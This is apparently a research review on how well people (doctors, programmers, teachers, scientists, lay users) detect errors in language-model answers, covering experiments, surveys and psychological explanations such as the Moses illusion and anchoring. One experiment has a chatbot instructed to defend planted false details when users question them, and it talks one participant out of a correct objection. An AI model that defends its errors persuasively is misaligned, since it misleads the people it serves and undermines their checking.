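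Physicians shown the traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the cues used other models to indicate which recommendations to doubt, so physicians were not detecting errors unaided. The scores cover all six cases, so the increase may also reflect greater use of correct recommendations.

### Programmers with tools to check an answer

Programmers can often run the code in an answer to see whether it works. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, took 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They put the questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and judged that 52% of the answers contained an error. The errors occurred naturally, but OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

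Twelve people then rated answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. Eleven were students and one was a professional software engineer, though all had at least three years of programming experience. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human's answer from Stack Overflow, in random order and with the same formatting. They had 20 minutes and reviewed answers to about five questions each, on average. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

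Kabir's participants overlooked 39% of the wrong answers, compared with miss rates of 30% before RLHF and 48% after it among the students in Wen's programming experiment. Kabir's participants also had the human answer as a clue, which a programmer asking a chatbot usually doesn't have. Four said they had compared the two answers to decide which made more sense.

All twelve participants had run code from at least one answer. According to Kabir and colleagues, participants often missed errors when checking an answer required running it in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. When asked about the errors they missed, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical and comprehensive explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

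However, the researchers found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they overlooked errors in answers about it. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. The participants gave just 56 ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and most described themselves as proficient programmers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Teachers and errors of judgement

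Professionals also review judgements that nobody can check by running code or looking up a fact. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. The participants then saw the marks and reasons given by EduPanel, an AI system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and rated how far they agreed with each mark.

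The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's marks by at least two points. They told the teachers to verify the marks because the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them that errors had been planted. The analysis covers 26 errors that the researchers considered verifiable from the video alone. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a detection. The d′ values here are calculated from the detection rates and the overall false alarm rate of 10%.

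| Size of the planted error | Detection rate | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |
| All planted errors | 44% | 1.13 |

Larger errors were easier to detect, as in Nahar's experiment with subtle and glaring fabrications. But the teachers did not object to 45% of four-point errors, which put the AI's mark at the wrong end of the scale. They detected 51% of the marks that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

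These were errors of judgement rather than fact. The teachers' marks agreed only moderately with each other, and a single researcher set the reference marks after reading comments from both the teachers and the AI. A teacher who accepted an altered mark may therefore have applied a different standard rather than missed an error.

The teachers often recognised a wrong mark without changing their own. They revised 21% of their marks when EduPanel's mark contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Leaving a mark unchanged was often reasonable, because they had formed their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Although the teachers failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, they rarely moved their own marks towards them. Only 17% of the revisions in response to planted errors went in that direction, or roughly 11 of 312 marks.

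### Different levels of experience, same cases

Comparing doctors in one experiment with lay readers in another mixes the effect of knowledge with differences between the tasks. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers have to give the same task to people with different levels of training.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, did this with 20 radiology residents (doctors training to become radiologists). Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

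The residents assessed 15 fictitious breast cases, presented as text reports. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the cases and two radiologists had checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The estimate either fitted the case or was deliberately wrong, and the two versions typically differed by 41 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

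Dratsch and colleagues had earlier tested 27 radiologists on real mammograms, without a language model. The radiologists saw a suggestion with each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were correct, which helped establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
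|---|---|---|
| Text cases: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Text cases: residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures for the text cases show how often residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. The right-hand column gives a minimum detection rate, because readers could reject the AI's suggestion and still be wrong.

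More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in both experiments. But wrong advice made almost no difference to the advanced residents, while the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms shown with wrong advice wrong. The difference between the tasks may explain part of this gap. In the text cases, a report had already described the findings, so a resident only had to know what they implied. Readers of a mammogram must first find and interpret the abnormality, and a wrong suggestion can influence what they see. Dratsch's radiologists may also have become too trusting because the first ten suggestions were correct.

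The danger was greatest in the text cases involving cancer, where a wrong estimate made the cancer look less likely. Early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. Advanced residents chose it 88% of the time with a correct estimate and 96% with a wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating fell from 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones among advanced residents, but only from 4 to 3 among early-stage residents. The early-stage residents therefore had some sense that the wrong estimates were less reliable, but often followed them anyway.

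*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a baseline without AI, which a comparison of right and wrong advice lacks. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI was again not a language model. When it wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

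So all three groups had rated these scans similarly when they worked alone. The very experienced readers differed mainly in how they responded to the AI's false alarms. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this result needs confirmation in a larger study.

### Lay people, students and doctors

The largest comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments in which 623 people with no medical training and 153 primary care physicians used a diagnostic AI with various kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026.

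Explanations by a language model affected lay people most. They raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students given the same task followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did, which suggests that practice protects against it better than textbook knowledge does.

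The physicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement, particularly if it came with a language model's explanation. This may help explain why the teachers rarely adopted EduPanel's wrong marks, since all of them had rated the videos first. Biro's physicians, by contrast, started from a finished reply. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the order in which people saw the AI's output may not be the main reason.

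### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience, from doctors just past residency to consultant haematologists (blood disease specialists). Each diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning.

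The two groups who did not specialize in blood diseases improved significantly after seeing the list, while the specialists, who had started at a higher level, did not. Seeing the reasoning as well led to no significant further improvement.

The researchers call a response "biased" if its list left out the right diagnosis. This error occurred naturally and was common in an earlier part of the study, where the best model left out the right diagnosis for about 30% of 158 patient records. When the list was biased, the odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high as with other lists (confidence interval 6 to nearly 5,900).

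Yu and colleagues conclude that biased responses can mislead doctors, but this odds ratio is poor evidence of that because it combines answers that got worse with answers that did not change, including those that were already right. It mainly shows that a list without the right diagnosis seldom helps anyone find it. The physicians also rated biased responses as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings do not show that they had noticed the omission.

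The study therefore supports the idea that less experienced doctors gain more from a good list. It does not show whether specialists are better at recognising a bad list, because the published odds ratios combine all four levels of experience.

Resisting wrong advice is less useful if an expert also resists right advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 may have helped so little because physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this. A high detection rate among experts may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to follow advice. This is less of a concern with the advanced breast-imaging residents, who trusted the correct estimates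 and distrusted the wrong ones.

### Knowing the field and knowing the case

Detecting an error can require knowledge of the field, the particular case, or both. A doctor can recognise outdated vaccine guidance from knowledge of the field alone. To see that a reply overlooks ketoacidosis, the doctor has to know its signs and notice them in this child's message.

In one of the teaching videos, participants had the whole case in front of them but apparently lacked the subject knowledge to spot an error. The video was about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the narrator said that DNA replication happens during prophase I. It actually happens before the division begins. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it. EduPanel identified the error. The error was in the video and not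 in model text, but it shows that teaching experience does not make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

Programmers can overlook an error when an answer is technically sound but solves a different problem from the one asked about. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, more than half of ChatGPT's wrong answers contained conceptual errors, meaning that the model had misunderstood the question. In one case, a programmer asked why the file-upload area on a web page was not working. ChatGPT discussed file paths and other possible causes, while the human answer corrected the page's HTML. A reader who knows web programming could miss ChatGPT's error, but the person who asked would probably discover it by trying the suggestions.

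Simulations often leave out what a professional would know about the case. The physicians in Biro's study could not draw on memories of the patients or earlier consultations. In practice, a doctor who knows which drugs a patient takes might be more likely to notice a wrong drug name. But familiarity could also lead a doctor to skim a routine reply, so we can't assume real detection rates would be higher.

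Knowledge of the case matters even more when AI scribes write up a consultation. If a note includes a plausible symptom that the patient never mentioned, a reader has no medical reason to doubt it. To catch the error, the doctor who was in the room has to remember what the patient said, and an equally expert colleague would need a recording. Even a very high detection rate on written cases would therefore be weak evidence of how well doctors check these notes.

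The medical results also may not apply to other professions. Recchia and colleagues gave their legal questions to freelancers rather than practising lawyers, and none of these experiments measured how often lawyers, intelligence analysts or military staff detect errors in model text. A lawyer can compare a draft contract with the client's instructions, much as a doctor can compare a reply with the patient's message. But an intelligence analyst who reads a summary of hundreds of reports may not have time to open them, and may miss an omission despite knowing the subject well.

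## Longer tasks, checking habits and what people say they do

Detection is harder to measure when people use a model to complete a task than in rating experiments. Nobody asks them to judge each answer, and researchers often have to infer what people noticed from the finished work alone.

### A quiz, a summary and a trip to Copenhagen

The 77 participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had 15 minutes for each task and a chatbot in a window beside it. In the quiz, they ranked 15 items, such as matches and oxygen tanks, by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert. They did this once with the chatbot, which gave a wrong ranking, and once without it. They then summarized a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered details, such as that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article said particulates. For the task about a trip to Copenhagen,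 the researchers planted 20 errors that a web search could expose, such as wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city. They also instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if a participant questioned them.

In the quiz, participants' rankings were significantly further from the experts' ranking when they had the chatbot. For the other two tasks, the paper shows histograms of the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work, but gives no average.

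Even an average would not give a detection rate, because someone who writes a short summary leaves out most of an article's details, including false ones, without necessarily noticing anything wrong. If 4 of the 11 errors remain, the missing 7 may include some that the participant corrected, some that they cut for length and some that they never read. The share of errors that disappear is therefore likely to overstate the share that people detected.

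The experiment is more informative about behaviour because a browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers looked for patterns linked to high or low overreliance.

- **Copying:** In the trip task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the pasted text.
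- **Reading the task:** In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low overreliance began by reading the task page. This pattern never appeared among those with high overreliance.
- **Returning to the chatbot:** In the quiz, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Those with low overreliance read the answer first and then ranked the items on their own.

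Copying and overreliance are linked partly because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes every error in it. Participants may also have copied heavily because the researchers told them to use the chatbot and set tasks that they would need its help to finish in time.

Nine participants in the quiz showed another pattern, which suggests that people can suspect an error and still accept it. They paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a message to the chatbot, such as "Why are salt tablets useful?" or "But there is no air on the moon?" They still had high overreliance. One wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

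Liu and colleagues suggest that such people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, the quiz did not allow outside sources, so participants who doubted the ranking could rely only on their own judgement and the chatbot.

### Choosing a car with a model or a search engine

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, recorded each query participants made, which makes it easier to tell whether anyone caught an error. They recruited 90 US participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs in each of five tasks. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

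Some participants used a conventional search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. The first four comparisons were routine. For the fifth, the researchers deliberately chose one that GPT-3.5 naturally tended to get wrong. It often gave one large SUV's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats folded down.

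| | Conventional search | Model-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, routine comparisons | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, fifth comparison | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The records of people's queries suggest that nobody detected the error in the fifth task, so the 47% is probably not a detection rate. Of the 51 people with the model-based tool, 27 chose the wrong vehicle after receiving a wrong answer, and the 24 (47%) who chose correctly had received correct information. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked again about the same vehicle and measurement, even though the figure was unusually small for such a large vehicle.

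So none of the 27 people who saw the error detected it. With so few people, the result is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%.

How people phrased their questions made more difference than how they judged the answers. Most of the 23 people who asked one question and got a wrong answer had pasted the task instructions into the search box. All eleven people who made at least four queries received correct figures. Breaking the problem into smaller questions seems to have prevented the error, so these people had no error to detect.

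Participants rated the two tools as about equally reliable, even though many users of the model-based tool had just received a wrong answer. They got no bonus for choosing correctly and had probably received good answers in the first four tasks, so they had little reason to double-check the fifth. People may be more careful when they are about to spend their own money on a car.

### What makes people suspicious

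Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways people can become suspicious of an answer. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as an implausible figure or a contradiction. Or a person may know that a certain kind of content, such as a citation or a refund rule, is often wrong or has serious consequences, and check it even though it looks fine. The second way is especially important for convincing errors, which give no visible reason for doubt. But none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content, so it is unclear how often people check for this reason.

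Their review focuses on AI advisers that organisations offer, such as an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. It gives no rate of its own for how often users become suspicious without prompting or check an answer. Direct studies of such advisers in real settings are rare, so most of its evidence comes from related tasks such as searching for products or answering quiz questions.

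Results from those tasks may not apply to company chatbots. A customer may reasonably treat a chatbot's answer as the company's own and see no need to check it against the company's website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

The review also describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual resources. Much of the failure must have arisen in the exchange between person and model, for example because people described symptoms incompletely or did not follow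 correct advice. Researchers who looked only at the final decision could easily mistake such failures for undetected errors.

### Marking doubtful passages

If people rarely become suspicious by themselves, software could show them which parts of an answer to check. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 120 people. All of them used a search tool built on GPT-3, an older model for which the researchers could see the probability of each word or number it produced. Two groups saw a red highlight on any measurement with a probability of 50% or less. One of these groups also saw a green highlight on the other measurements. A control group saw plain text.

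Participants made three comparisons, and the model was likely to get the last one wrong. In that comparison, 26% of the control group chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of people who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green. Accuracy in the first two comparisons was high in all three groups.

The improvement came mainly from people asking another question when they saw a red figure. The clearest evidence comes from participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once.

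| Asked a meaningful follow-up question | Second task, answer usually right | Third task, answer usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Without highlighting, people were no more likely to follow up on a wrong answer than on a right one. With highlighting, they followed up on 21% of answers in the second task and 48% in the third, so the highlights did more than make people generally suspicious. Even with highlighting, about half the people asked no meaningful follow-up question in the third task.

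The experiment's conditions favoured highlighting. The model's mistakes tended to have low probabilities, so the red marks usually appeared in the right place. The researchers had also given the model correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so anyone who asked again would usually get the right figure. An ordinary chatbot might repeat the error when asked again.

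*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a field experiment with business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture. They reviewed text written by a language model, using a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions. The highlighting increased accuracy without significantly increasing review time.

A gain in overall accuracy does not show what happens to errors that the software fails to mark. Readers might take unmarked text as already checked and read it less carefully. The overall detection rate depends on both kinds of error:

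detection rate = (share of errors marked × detection rate for marked errors) + (share unmarked × detection rate for unmarked errors)

Suppose readers catch 20% of errors without highlighting and 50% of the errors that software highlights. If the software highlights 70% of errors and readers stay as careful with the rest, they catch 41% overall. If they stop looking for errors in unhighlighted text, they still catch 35%. But if the software highlights only 30% of errors and readers ignore the rest, they catch 15%, which is less than the 20% they catch without highlighting. These figures are invented, but they show why a highlighting tool needs testing on the errors it misses.

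Some evidence also suggests that highlighting can make people more cautious without improving their judgment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared highlighting uncertain words with a permanent disclaimer and with advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, 400 people used the model's advice to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate quantities in pictures. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But the methods generally did not help people follow good advice while rejecting bad advice, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

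The results may differ from those of the car experiment because a shopper who became suspicious of a red figure could look it up again, whereas someone who sees a highlighted word in an argument about a logic puzzle still has to solve the puzzle.

### Ten scientists and their own papers

Experts know their own publications better than almost any other text, so they should be well placed to notice errors about them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience, recruited through networks at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each picked three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered using passages from the papers.

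The scientists read the answers for the first time during a two-hour session and commented aloud on any shortcomings. They then reread the answers with a checklist of possible errors. Unlike people in the car experiment, they knew they were supposed to find faults, but during the first reading nobody told them which kinds to look for.

Without the checklist, all ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted something in their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. A few others came across wrong details by chance, including one who spotted an error in their own name.

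Many more participants found invented citation details, such as false journal names or page numbers, when they used the checklist. The paper's table lists eight scientists, but its text identifies only five. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because everyone used it on a second reading and no group reread the answers without it. Its 34 questions also tired the participants.

The scientists could often recognise a misinterpretation from memory, but few people remember the page numbers or digital identifiers of the works they cite, so they usually have to look up these details to find errors in them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists skipped this step because it takes time and because they did not know that models often invent citations. The second explanation fits the idea that people check plausible content only if they know such content is often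 wrong.

The researchers counted how many scientists noticed each type of error at least once but did not establish how many errors the answers contained, so the results do not provide a detection rate. A scientist who found one invented citation and missed five would count as having noticed that type of error.

### What people say about checking

Survey results are more reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

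The survey also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check results. Of the 890 who gave a relevant response, 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, such as a search engine or the links in the answer.

Some people skipped checking because the task was unimportant or because they trusted the model. One trusted it because it "has access to the entire internet". Others thought checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to save time. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote.

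Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample does not represent the general population. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do.

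The share who always check is about three times as high as in the US survey, but the two figures are hard to compare. In the US survey, 28% simply answered yes when asked whether they check, and some of them might have said "always" if asked how often.

Other surveys appear to show less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and a survey by the consulting firm EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content. These results do not necessarily contradict the US survey. Someone who checks one answer in 20 can truthfully say both that they sometimes check and that they have relied on output without checking it.

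People's descriptions of their habits can also be inconsistent. Some of Ryser's participants said they always verify a model's output but also said they used its summaries uncritically. They may not have thought of a summary as something to verify, even though it can contain false statements. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, several people with high overreliance said they had checked the chatbot's summary only quickly or roughly, so they could have answered yes to a survey question about checking.

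Many people appear to check less in experiments than surveys suggest. In the car experiment, 30 of the 51 people with the model-based tool asked only one question before deciding in the fifth task, and most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source link. But these tasks had little at stake, and survey respondents often said they check when a result matters, so the difference does not show that people exaggerate how much they check.

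The US survey also asked people to mark the parts of possible notices that they liked or found helpful. Favourable marks outnumbered unfavourable ones by four to one for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to one for a reminder that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues recommend specific advice on how to check instead of repeated general warnings. This seems sensible, as most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, but the survey did not test whether a notice that people like makes them check more.

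### Why surveys cannot provide a detection rate

People surveyed about errors in language model answers can report only the ones they remember catching, so researchers cannot tell from a survey how many wrong answers each person received.

If two people each read 1,000 answers and notice 20 errors, both would tell a survey that about 2% of the answers were wrong. But if the first person's answers contained 20 errors and the second person's contained 100, their detection rates were 100% and 20%.

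In Ryser's survey, 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Those who said no may have received only correct answers, or they may have accepted every wrong one. Another participant felt insecure about every answer they had ever received from AI after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey.

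Missing errors can also lead people to stop checking. Some respondents in the US survey said they used to check results but had come to trust the model over time. That trust is reasonable if their checks were thorough and found few errors. But a person whose checks miss most errors will also find few, and may conclude that the model is reliable.

Asking people how often they check does not solve the problem. If they detect errors only by checking, then

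detection rate = share of wrong answers checked × share of those checks that expose the error

Someone who checks half of the wrong answers and finds the error in 60% of those has a detection rate of 30%. A survey can at best provide an estimate of how often people check answers in general, not how often they check wrong answers or how often those checks succeed. Even a person who checks everything can have a low detection rate, as the long online searches in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues showed.

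When people check selectively, the type of error also affects whether they catch it. In the US survey, 11% volunteered that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this strategy can fail when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. Someone who uses it could check many answers and catch many obvious mistakes, but still miss nearly all the convincing ones.

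Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. Logs could show which answers people questioned, but researchers would still have to establish independently which answers were wrong. They would also need to record what people did outside the chat, since looking something up on another website or asking a colleague may leave no trace in the conversation.

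## Psychological accounts of why wrong answers are accepted

A reader who checks only suspicious answers will miss errors that seem plausible. Psychologists studied why people miss errors decades before chatbots existed, and their explanations differ. The reader may know enough to spot the error but not use that knowledge, may consider the answer and find it convincing, or may decide that checking is not worth the effort.

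### Knowing better and still missing it

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in 1981. In their first experiment, people answered about half of such distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. Psychologists call this failure to apply what one knows "knowledge neglect".

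Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review earlier experiments that ruled out several simple explanations. The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with memory only roughly and accept it if enough of it fits. They accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but would not accept Nixon. The experiments ruled out skipping the wrong word, because people spend at least as long reading it when they miss the error as when they catch it. They also ruled out politely answering the question the researcher seemed to mean, because people find it harder to follow instructions to report distortions than instructions to ignore them.

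People can fall for the illusion even when they have just read the correct fact. In one experiment by Kamas and colleagues, students read the true statement about Noah, along with many others, shortly before answering the questions. They still overlooked 29% of the distortions.

In another experiment, half of the students answered questions and reported distortions, while the others only looked for distortions. The analysis included only facts that a student turned out to know. Those who only looked for distortions detected 62% of them, compared with 40% for those who also answered questions, but their false alarm rate was also higher, at 11% compared with 5%. Calculated from these percentages, d′, a measure of sensitivity, was 1.53 for those who only looked for distortions and 1.39 for the others, and the researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity. The higher detection rate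 came mostly from a greater readiness to object. Printing the critical word in capitals did increase sensitivity, but students still overlooked 25% of the distortions, compared with 34% without capitals.

If readers of model answers also check them only roughly against memory, errors close to the truth should be the hardest to catch. Nahar's results on subtle and glaring fabrications fit this prediction. Similar-sounding names can cause the same problem. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon.

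The effect of Nahar's warning fits partial matching less well. The warning seems to have improved sensitivity a little, whereas a general instruction to look for distortions did not significantly improve it among Kamas's students. Partial matching also explains a missed error only if the reader knew the fact, and someone who accepted a wrong height for Napoleon may never have known the right one. Kamas and colleagues tested for this knowledge afterwards, but experiments on model answers rarely do.

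### Belief as the default

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something triggers suspicion. This assumption is usually right because most communication is honest. Even people who are looking for lies are poor at spotting them. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truthful statements, a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.20.

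The theory predicts that people who use a chatbot to get something done will rarely consider whether its answers are true. The car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which nobody questioned the wrong cargo figure, fits this prediction well.

However, the lack of a trigger for suspicion cannot explain every undetected error, because about 70% of people accepted a wrong answer from Theta even when its explanation contradicted itself. Levine's theory is also about honesty, whereas a chatbot's answer can be wrong without any intention to deceive. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so they have a reason for doubt that they usually lack with an honest friend.

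### Easy reading and repetition

In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements, both true and false, rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The usual explanation of this "illusory truth effect" is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

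Other things that make a statement easier to process can have a similar effect. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe experiments in which people were more likely to believe a statement when it rhymed or was printed in a clearer colour contrast. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either an easy-to-read or a hard-to-read font. Of the students given the easy-to-read font, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% of those given the hard-to-read one.

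The difficult font also made students worse at a question without an error. Only 53% named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, compared with 88% of those with the easy font. The difficult font apparently made students doubt their first answer whether or not it was right. This is weak evidence because there were so few students. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues tested a related claim, that difficult fonts help people solve tricky maths problems, by pooling the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. They found no effect.

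Language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so readers who take smoothness as a sign of truth will accept more of both right and wrong answers. Contradictions should make reading less smooth and lead people to agree less with both, as they did in the experiment with companion videos. But Wen's evaluators missed more of the wrong programs when the model had been trained with RLHF, even though those programs were harder to read. The evaluators relied mainly on tests, so ease of reading probably mattered less to them.

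### The feeling of having understood

An explanation can give readers a sense of understanding that they have not tested. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step account of how a device worked. They had mistaken familiarity with the device for knowledge of its mechanism.

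Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a model's explanation may similarly make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the finding that people were more confident in Theta's wrong answers when those answers came with an explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports the same effect from a new interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

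Palod and colleagues found that every type of explanation somewhat improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations give readers a false sense of understanding. A more direct test would be to have readers restate an explanation in their own words before accepting the answer. If a false sense of understanding is the problem, their confidence should fall, most of all where the explanation has a gap.

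### After seeing an answer

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This effect, called anchoring, can combine with confirmation bias when people then look for evidence that supports the answer they were given.

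Both effects predict that people will resist a wrong answer better if they form their own opinion first. The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues did defer more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. But in the conversation experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone gave an initial opinion, and the probability they assigned to the model's answer still rose on average from 53% before the conversation to 81% afterwards. The odds they gave the answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

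That shift could occur without bias. Participants knew the model was usually right, and it had been right on three quarters of the questions. For a question with two possible answers, a source that is right 75% of the time should raise a probability of 53% to about 77%. The conversation also provided evidence, so 81% is not obviously excessive. The increase in confidence after people researched GPT-4's wrong answers online is better evidence of confirmation bias, but some of the pages they found may have seemed to support those answers.

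Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants in the experiment may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, without getting any better at judging its arguments. But people may have exchanged more messages about harder questions, so the longer conversations may not have made them less accurate.

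### Whether a check is worth the effort

A person may also accept an answer because checking costs more than it is likely to save. A check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check exposes it × cost of missing it > cost of checking

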